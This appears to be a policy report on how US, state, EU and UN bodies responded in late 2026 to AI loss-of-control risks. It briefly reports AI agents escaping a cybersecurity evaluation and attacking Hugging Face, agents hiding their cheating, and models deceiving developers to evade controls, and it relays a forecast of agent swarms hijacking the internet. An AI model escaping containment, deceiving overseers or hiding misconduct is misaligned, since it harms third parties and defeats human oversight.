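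Trump argued against new AI laws in a post on September 14, calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX." He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." He wrote that China had just announced it would do nothing to stand in AI's way. He expected AI and data centers to become the greatest engine of economic development in history, and complained that Google was planning to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was milder, saying Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules.

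At the signing, Trump added that the companies "understand that they have to self-police." *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) gives some support to the economic part of the argument, noting that spending on data centers and computer equipment had sped up the economy and lifted the stock market. A voluntary accord can also start at once, whereas a law needs votes, then regulations, then staff to enforce them.

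The claim that the danger is a hoax is harder to reconcile with the administration's actions. In June it used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. In early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current practice as close to requiring approval before a model's release. The administration therefore restrains AI companies, but at its own discretion. Before the breach, Basumallik and colleagues objected that the government was relying on legally doubtful powers that were never designed for AI and that give the affected company no due process. On that view, a statute would protect developers as well as the public.

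The accord's text leaves room for one. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

### What the three federal proposals would require

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
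|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Release of a new model | Government can block it | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
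| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the July version, H.R. 9925, would require anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. These thresholds would exempt nearly all start-ups.

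That bill defined a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing reported about the Hugging Face breach comes close to that threshold. A law aimed at catastrophes therefore has to define reportable incidents more broadly to cover the warnings that come before them. Unlike the state laws, the June draft left out of its reportable incidents cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Painter's testimony about agents hiding their cheating describes roughly that kind of behavior.

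The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the July bill still let developers decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. The revised version gives the government power to block the release of such a model.

Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by creating a licensing system. In September Schiff had favored placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and he introduced the bill 81 days later. Licensing requires the developer to show that a model is acceptable before selling it. But a license for release comes too late to cover a model that is still being tested, as in the Hugging Face breach.

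The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the Hugging Face breach. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also mentions civil penalties and quotes Jacobs on models that break out of test environments and hack other companies.

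Even this draft might not have prevented the breach, because the agents escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation and all three proposals rely on more evaluation. Testing dangerous abilities is dangerous if the tester can't contain the model, so rules about how to run a test matter as much as the requirement to run one. Liability has the advantage of applying at any stage of development and giving the company a reason to fix whatever weakness it finds. It works less well for harms too large for any company to pay for.

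### What states and the EU already require

Some governments have acted. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU already requires developers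 to assess systemic risks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may be the first to use such powers over the 2026 incidents. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which has also disclosed escapes, how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act, like a license that applies only at release, does not regulate the testing during which these incidents happened.

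### Why Congress has not passed a law

The simplest explanation is that the people who schedule House votes did not want one. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. Committees were therefore not the only obstacle, but the count includes AI bills of every kind, so it doesn't show how many members would support strict safety rules.

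Leaders had a convenient reason to wait because an election was approaching. Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November 3 election. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes, which means support from both parties. The election explains the lack of votes in October, but not why Congress had passed nothing in the previous three years. A Speaker who considered AI urgent could also have kept members in Washington for another week.

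In September, supporters of regulation also disagreed about what to pass. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, some of them meant to help the industry grow. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted a kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Hawley wanted a federal evaluation program. Senators told Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that none of these proposals would advance. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a broad coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of state laws.

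Those differences have since narrowed. The three December proposals share a basic structure and give the coalition much of what it asked for. Disagreement over remedies therefore explains the failure to act in September better than it explains what is happening now.

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal bill overriding state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. The July bill covered fewer kinds of state law, but its override had no end date. ARI pointed out that the override would start immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace state oversight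 would take years to appear.

The case for an override is that a company should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. The original FRONTIER Act promised "uniform national standards," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That aim is reasonable if the national rules are strong. But by December, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. Dropping the override may have lost votes, since Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three bills, praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Republicans are therefore divided on the override, and a bill without one may still have a chance.

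Lawmakers in both parties fear losing to China. At the September hearing, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said lawmakers were "between a rock and a hard place" if China did not accept similar limits, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. His argument is a good one for agents that cause disorder at home, but it is less reassuring about military systems.

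This fear is a plausible reason to oppose a limit on how fast capabilities may grow, but not to oppose incident reports or audits, which would barely slow a company down. Congress has not required those either, so competition with China can't fully explain its inaction.

The influence of industry lobbying is hard to measure because most of it happens in private. In October, however, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. This is one journalist's reading, but it fits Olson's expectation that even companies that ask for regulation will prefer rules that burden them little. Lobbying has not visibly weakened the proposals in Congress,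 which became stronger after the leak, but none of them has yet reached negotiations over the final text.

The industry also funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the midterms. Leading the Future, a political network that wants light national rules in place of state ones, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 from donors that included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These are early fundraising figures, not totals for the election. Final totals will be available at the earliest when political committees file their year-end reports, due on January 31, 2027, and may be incomplete because nonprofit groups don't have to disclose everything.

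It's not clear whether the campaign spending delayed legislation. A legislator who expects a well-funded opponent has a reason to stay quiet about AI until after the election, and the two strongest proposals did appear after November 3. But long bills take time to draft, and sponsors who began work in September would have finished at about the same time without any campaign spending.

Opposition from the president and the Speaker seems the most important of these explanations, because it would have stopped a bill even if its supporters had agreed on the text. Fear of China and pressure from companies probably strengthened that opposition. Because of the elections, Democrats will control Congress from January, according to Hashim and colleagues, so Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on. But Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

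The proposals also have very little time left, because every bill that has not passed dies when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors have to start again. AI safety is also competing with other AI issues for lawmakers' time. In the first week of December, both chambers held hearings about allegations that Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act early in 2027, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a dangerous model. Most of the Act's other requirements would take effect 18 months later, in the second half of 2028.

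## The UN General Assembly week of September 2026

Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers meet in New York every September for the opening of the UN General Assembly's annual session. In 2026 their main week began on September 21, two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The risk of losing control of AI was probably higher on the international agenda that week than ever before. Twenty governments called for human control over the most capable models, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for safeguards. By early December, the week had been followed by talks between the United States and China and by another declaration, but not by any binding international rule.

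### Amodei's plan to slow down

Much of the debate started with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published on September 12 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had become convinced that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

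The Hugging Face breach also alarmed Amodei. He thought that within six to twelve months (between March and September 2027), an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast is about what AI could do, so it could be right even if no such attack happens.

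Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives a team of outside experts the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models.
- Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
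- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. But Amodei noted that some of the most useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

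The essay is also a late answer to the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about research, but it's less convincing as a reply to the letter's other demands, such as new regulators and audits, which take years to set up however capable the models are.

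Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei. Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, did not think the companies should be in charge of slowing themselves down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei presented it as an advantage of coordinated pacing that developers would keep their commercial position.

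That motive can't explain why Altman, whose company was trailing, supported the plan. Karpf's objection is also stronger against agreements among companies than against embedded evaluators, who at least come from outside. But in a voluntary scheme, the company probably chooses its own evaluators and can ask them to leave.

Two senior UN officials took up the subject within days. On September 14, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote to governments and AI developers about "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives," according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Türk complained that humanity depends almost entirely on a few powerful companies to make the right choices.

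On September 16, Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety." He wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) also reports that Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the proposed slowdown the same day, saying that every AI company has to ensure its technology is safe.

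A reporter asked Guterres why the UN wasn't holding an AI summit the following week, when leaders would already be in New York. Guterres answered that there was no time to prepare one, though he favored a "serious international summit" at the right moment. Jerome Glenn and his allies had been asking for a special session on AGI since 2024. If governments had taken up the request even a year earlier, the UN might have had a meeting ready when the public mood changed and what Kingdon calls a policy window opened.

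### The week in New York

On September 21, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling," according to the Future of Life Institute statement *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). In July, the panel's co-chairs had said only that control was not guaranteed. The panel can't recommend policy, so its warning included no proposal.

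The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of governments in publishing a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre counts 22 countries. This appears to be President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which first listed 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). A day later the total was 21 countries and the Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

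The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation." They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of ability.

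Such an institution would be close to what Glenn's panel wanted and more ambitious than anything in the four summit declarations. But the leaders addressed their request for mandatory tests to companies, and only a government can make a test mandatory. The leaders also named no thresholds, budget or deadline.

The first list of signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain, France or India. Few of the countries on it have a leading AI developer, which fits the expectation that countries without one will be the first to ask for strict rules. Kenya's William Ruto and South Africa's Cyril Ramaphosa signed, although Iluobe and Selvan had found long-term AI risks largely absent from African governments' strategies and speeches. The text also warned against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which probably helped win their support. The 20 governments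 on the list are only about a fifth of the 97 needed to request a special session.

Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI in a farewell address to world leaders on Tuesday. France's Emmanuel Macron and Finland's Alexander Stubb asked for stronger controls, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

France convened the Security Council on Wednesday. According to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Altman told its members that "we could lose control of the future to AI." He and Amodei both warned against letting one company or country control the technology. Amodei also asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said governments could not ignore the company heads "because they are right." Liberia's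 ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe.

The Security Council is the one UN body that could have imposed a rule quickly. UN members must carry out its decisions, and in 2004 it required all of them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. But such a decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Neither the United States nor China, both permanent members, wanted what the company heads were asking for.

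None of the texts from that week or the lead-up to it created a legal duty, but they differ in whether their authors promised to act themselves.

| Date | Text or speech | Operative words | Who promised to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei's essay | "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" | Anthropic, on evaluators only |
| September 14 | Türk's letter | "mobilise urgently through multilateral fora" | Nobody |
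| September 16 | Guterres to reporters | "national action is essential" | The UN, to keep exploring ideas |
| September 21 | Scientific panel's warning | Safeguards are "unravelling" | Nobody |
| September 21 | Leaders' Call | "explore creating an international institution" | Nobody, though the signatories' own governments are among those addressed |
| September 22 | Guterres's farewell address | "responsible pacing" | Nobody |
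| September 23 | Miliband to the Security Council | AI control at the heart of Britain's G20 year | Britain, in 2027 |

### Three kinds of dissent

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development or to constrain it" through new global structures. He added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits.

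There is a reasonable case for the American position. Most frontier developers are American, so a global body could give most of the votes to countries that would bear little of the burden of its rules. If inspectors couldn't find out what Chinese developers were doing, the rules would also bind American companies more tightly than their rivals. The speech offered no way to deal with an AI system that escapes in one country and does damage in another. But two days later the White House announced an agreement with China on a channel for AI incidents, so the administration seems to object to global institutions more than to cooperation.

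China's ambassador, Fu Cong, stressed that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and against unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony," and he urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Open models appeal to countries with no AI developer of their own, because a foreign company can't raise the price of a model they already have or cut them off from it. But nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it, and users can strip out its safeguards. A government could still require tests before a model is published, so openness is compatible with some safety rules.

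ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping took a more cautious tone than Trump and said AI must develop under human control. His statement closely matches the main sentence of the leaders' Call. China accepts the principle, but its UN ambassador used the Council meeting to talk about access and fair treatment. Each government's position also suits its own industry, since the leading American companies mostly sell access to closed models, while the best open models are Chinese.

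Campaigners welcomed the speeches but thought they lacked practical measures. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, wanted every country to adopt four immediately: licenses before a company develops a system and again before it releases one, liability that includes criminal penalties for executives, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and exclusion of companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. On September 28, a week after the leaders' Call was published, his colleague Mark Brakel responded with a narrower demand in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). He wanted to start with recursive self-improvement, the process that had worried Amodei.

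The demand to exclude unsafe companies is the best answer to governments that say they can do nothing without Washington. Australia, Canada or Germany can't tell OpenAI how to train a model, but they can decide whether it may sell one to their citizens. The licensing demand is more problematic because Aguirre wanted companies to guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe, and Bengio had said in July that nobody can give such technical guarantees. Taken literally, the demand would ban frontier AI for now. The institute might welcome that, but most of the leaders who signed the Call would not.

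### The Trump–Xi meetings

Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit while the Security Council was meeting. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The next exchange was due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces a Chinese government statement with almost the same wording, so the two sides seem to have agreed on the text in advance.

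The main difference was vocabulary. The White House called the subject "super intelligence," while the Chinese statement kept "AI." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence." As a result, counting mentions of superintelligence in American documents after September 2026 will not be a reliable way to measure attention to it, because many of the mentions will refer to ordinary chatbots.

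An incident channel is useful even if the two governments disagree about everything else. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government unless they quickly received a credible explanation. In Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), analysts gave the same reason for valuing such modest steps after a summit without major breakthroughs. The two sides also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. But a channel only helps governments respond to accidents and doesn't require anyone to prevent them.

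The dialogue appears to have started on time. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported on November 11 that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched it (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Neither government seems to have published any result or announced that the incident channel is working.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the meeting was warm but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. A day later, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the truce.

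The US export controls make a deal on safety harder because China has less reason to accept limits from a government that is trying to hold back its industry. But the United States could also offer to ease the controls in exchange for a deal. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls, which rules out that trade.

### Other promises by December 2026

The most direct follow-up to the week came from Paris on November 9, when six governments, ten companies and four civil society organizations signed a declaration that cites both the Security Council meeting and the leaders' Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the government signatories. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI.

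The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering both misuse and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. These promises are more concrete than those in the September Call, and outsiders will be able to see whether the results appear. France's participation is also a change, since the statement from its own AI summit 21 months earlier mentioned neither catastrophic risk nor loss of control.

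The companies also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. How much this adds depends on the country. EU law already contains such standards, so there the companies are mostly promising to obey existing law. In countries that have set no standards for frontier AI, the promise adds no requirements.

Miliband told the Security Council that when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027, it will seek a single set of global standards for safe AI development. It is too early to judge the plan. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both the United States and China and is small enough to negotiate. But it works by consensus, so the United States alone could block anything specific, and its declarations have no legal force. Britain would be more persuasive if it had introduced the law on powerful AI models that Labour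 promised in 2024. If Amodei's forecast is right, the dangerous capabilities could arrive before Britain's year leading the G20 ends.

Amodei's promises went further than most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He argues that the accord between Trump and six AI companies encouraged similar steps across the industry. That is partly true, but the auditors the accord calls for would probably learn much less than evaluators with an employee's access.

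The new essay also outlines legislation that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from ever becoming complete, and would pace progress at the frontier. The speed limits would be the largest change from current law, and they resemble a power that the SAFE AI Act would give the US government. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Anthropic had been circulating a much weaker draft bill in October, so its lobbying on the bills of 2027 will be a better guide to its position than the essay.

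Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, while continuing smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In September Amodei had hoped slowing down would gain a year or two. The difference supports his argument that one company can't do much alone, but it also means the most visible result of the September appeals has barely delayed those capabilities.

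Governments did make some progress on autonomous weapons, the "killer robots" that Guterres had warned about that week. On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva decided to start developing rules for them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. At that speed, a treaty on AGI would arrive long after many developers expect to have built AGI.

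### Is it neglect if leaders speak and no rule follows?

Governments paid attention to AI risk in September 2026, by several of the usual indicators. Officials mentioned it often and met formally to discuss it, and the speakers were of the highest rank. Critics can no longer say that the leaders of the governments present have never heard of the problem, but they can still say that those governments haven't acted. There are at least two possible reasons for this inaction.

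One explanation is that a leader who signs a declaration gets credit for concern without having to pay for inspectors or annoy an industry. The leaders' Call fits this fairly well, since it came with no money, staff or deadline. Seventy-five days is too short to negotiate a treaty, but long enough to announce a bill or fund a testing laboratory.

The other reason for the slow response is disagreement. American officials listened to Altman and Amodei but argued that global rules would do more harm than good. A government that rejects a proposal after considering it isn't neglecting the issue, though it may be making a terrible mistake. More briefings and open letters are unlikely to change the American position unless they address the officials' objections about China, economic growth and who would control a global body.

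The charge of neglect is therefore fairer against the governments that signed the Call. They have said in writing that the risks are serious and that testing should be mandatory. Eight of the 20 countries on the first list belong to the EU, whose AI Act already puts some duties on frontier developers. The other 12 could pass their own laws without permission from the United States or China.

These governments have a reason to hesitate. A company might withdraw its models from Iceland or Moldova rather than submit to a separate set of tests, since it would lose little by leaving. If all 12 adopted the same rules and accepted one another's test results, leaving would cost the company much more. The Call's signatories could arrange this among themselves, and whether any of them tries will be better evidence of their commitment to it than another declaration.

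## American voters in autumn 2026, who worry about AI but rank it low

The mandatory tests that Finland, Norway and their allies asked for in September would probably be popular in the United States. Most Americans surveyed in the following days wanted independent safety standards for AI companies, and most were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when Gallup asked people earlier that month to name the country's most important problem, only about 1% named something related to technology. That low ranking helps explain why Congress could go so long without acting, despite public support.

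### How worried people were

Pollsters asked directly about the dangers of AI in three national polls in late September and early October. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about human survival in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed registered voters a few days later, and the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports their figures in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

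| Poll | Dates | Who answered | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 30–October 5 | Registered voters | Worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future | 62% |
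| Reuters/Ipsos | September 30–October 5 | Registered voters | The Trump administration doesn't take AI's risks seriously enough | 57% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 30–October 5 | Registered voters | Congress doesn't take them seriously enough | 54% |

The 73% is easy to overinterpret because it combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned, and the question was whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly answer "somewhat concerned."

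People also worry more about other harms from AI than about losing control of it. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 74% were worried about competition from foreign workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), was mainly concerned about losing work to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned loss of control, with a reference to the film *Terminator*.

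The support for regulation is more impressive because Quinnipiac's question mentioned a downside, and 86% still supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Reuters and Ipsos found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favored stricter regulation.

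Most voters, then, agreed that their government neglects AI risk, though some may just have been expressing a low opinion of President Trump. AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, and *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, a Pew Research Center report (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), found that 68% disapproved of his performance as president. Because these figures are so close, the question about AI may have measured little beyond general disapproval of Trump. But a third of Republicans also thought the administration took the risks too lightly, and dislike of Trump is less likely to explain their answers.

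### What people name without a prompt

Every month, Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). The question doesn't mention AI or any other specific problem. People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. They can name more than one problem, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The figures below are from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

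| Problem named, 2026 | April | May | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of computers/technology | 1% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| All economic problems | 32% | 37% | 36% | 28% | 38% | 31% |
| Government/poor leadership | 28% | 26% | 26% | 28% | 25% | 30% |
| Immigration | 11% | 8% | 9% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| War in the Middle East | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 5% | 7% |

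The technology category could include complaints about social media or smartphones, so AI's own share may be below 1%. On the other hand, a person who fears losing a job to AI might say "jobs," and one who blames a data center for high electricity bills might say "energy." But in September, unemployment and jobs drew 1% and energy less than 0.5%, so even if all those answers had been about AI, the total would have been only about 2%.

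The July interviews ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the table allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem rose from under 0.5% in July to 1% in August, the same as in April. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people, so 1% is about ten people, and a change that small could easily be chance. The breach gave members of Congress a new argument for their bills but barely changed what Americans call the country's biggest problem.

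September's interviews began around the first of the month. If they took as long as July's, they ended before the week of UN meetings, so the table can't show whether those speeches had any effect. Polls about the midterm elections give a better idea of voters' views in October.

### AI among the midterm issues

From September 28 to October 4, Pew asked 3,917 registered voters how important various issues were to their vote. Kiley and colleagues report that 84% called the economy very important, followed by the future of democracy at 73% and healthcare at 68%. Education, immigration and foreign policy were each between 57% and 62%. In Gallup's survey of registered voters from October 1 to 19, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

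In an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults taken October 8–12, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). That was a respectable share for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections, but far behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), healthcare (69%) and the Iran war (64%).

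Voters had similar priorities for the next Congress. Sanders and Catalini (2026) report in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* that about eight in ten wanted lowering the cost of living to be one of its highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same of ending the war. AI also competed for voters' attention with unusually pressing issues that autumn. Inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years, and its importance reached a new high in early October, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026).

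It is hard to say whether people in other countries also worry about AI but rank it low. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a 2025 Gallup survey that asked people in 107 countries an open question about their country's most important problem. The economy was the most common answer worldwide, while Americans most often named politics. But the survey came before the events of 2026, and Axios gives no figure for AI. In Britain, the YouGov poll that ControlAI uses in its briefings measured support for safety rules but not how voters rank them.

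### Why the answers differ so much

AI's score in polls depends mostly on whether people have to choose between AI and other issues. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) is useful because voters could pick only a first and a second choice from a list of 16 issues that included AI.

| What people had to do | Poll | AI or technology | Top answer in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|
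| Name problems in their own words | Gallup, June | under 0.5% | Government/poor leadership, 26% |
| Pick the biggest issue from a list | Echelon Insights, June | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Pick the two biggest from the same list | Echelon Insights, June | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| Say which issues matter most to their vote | AP-NORC, October | 35% | The economy, 85% |
| Say whether AI's threat to survival concerns them | Quinnipiac, September | 73% | No other issue to compare |

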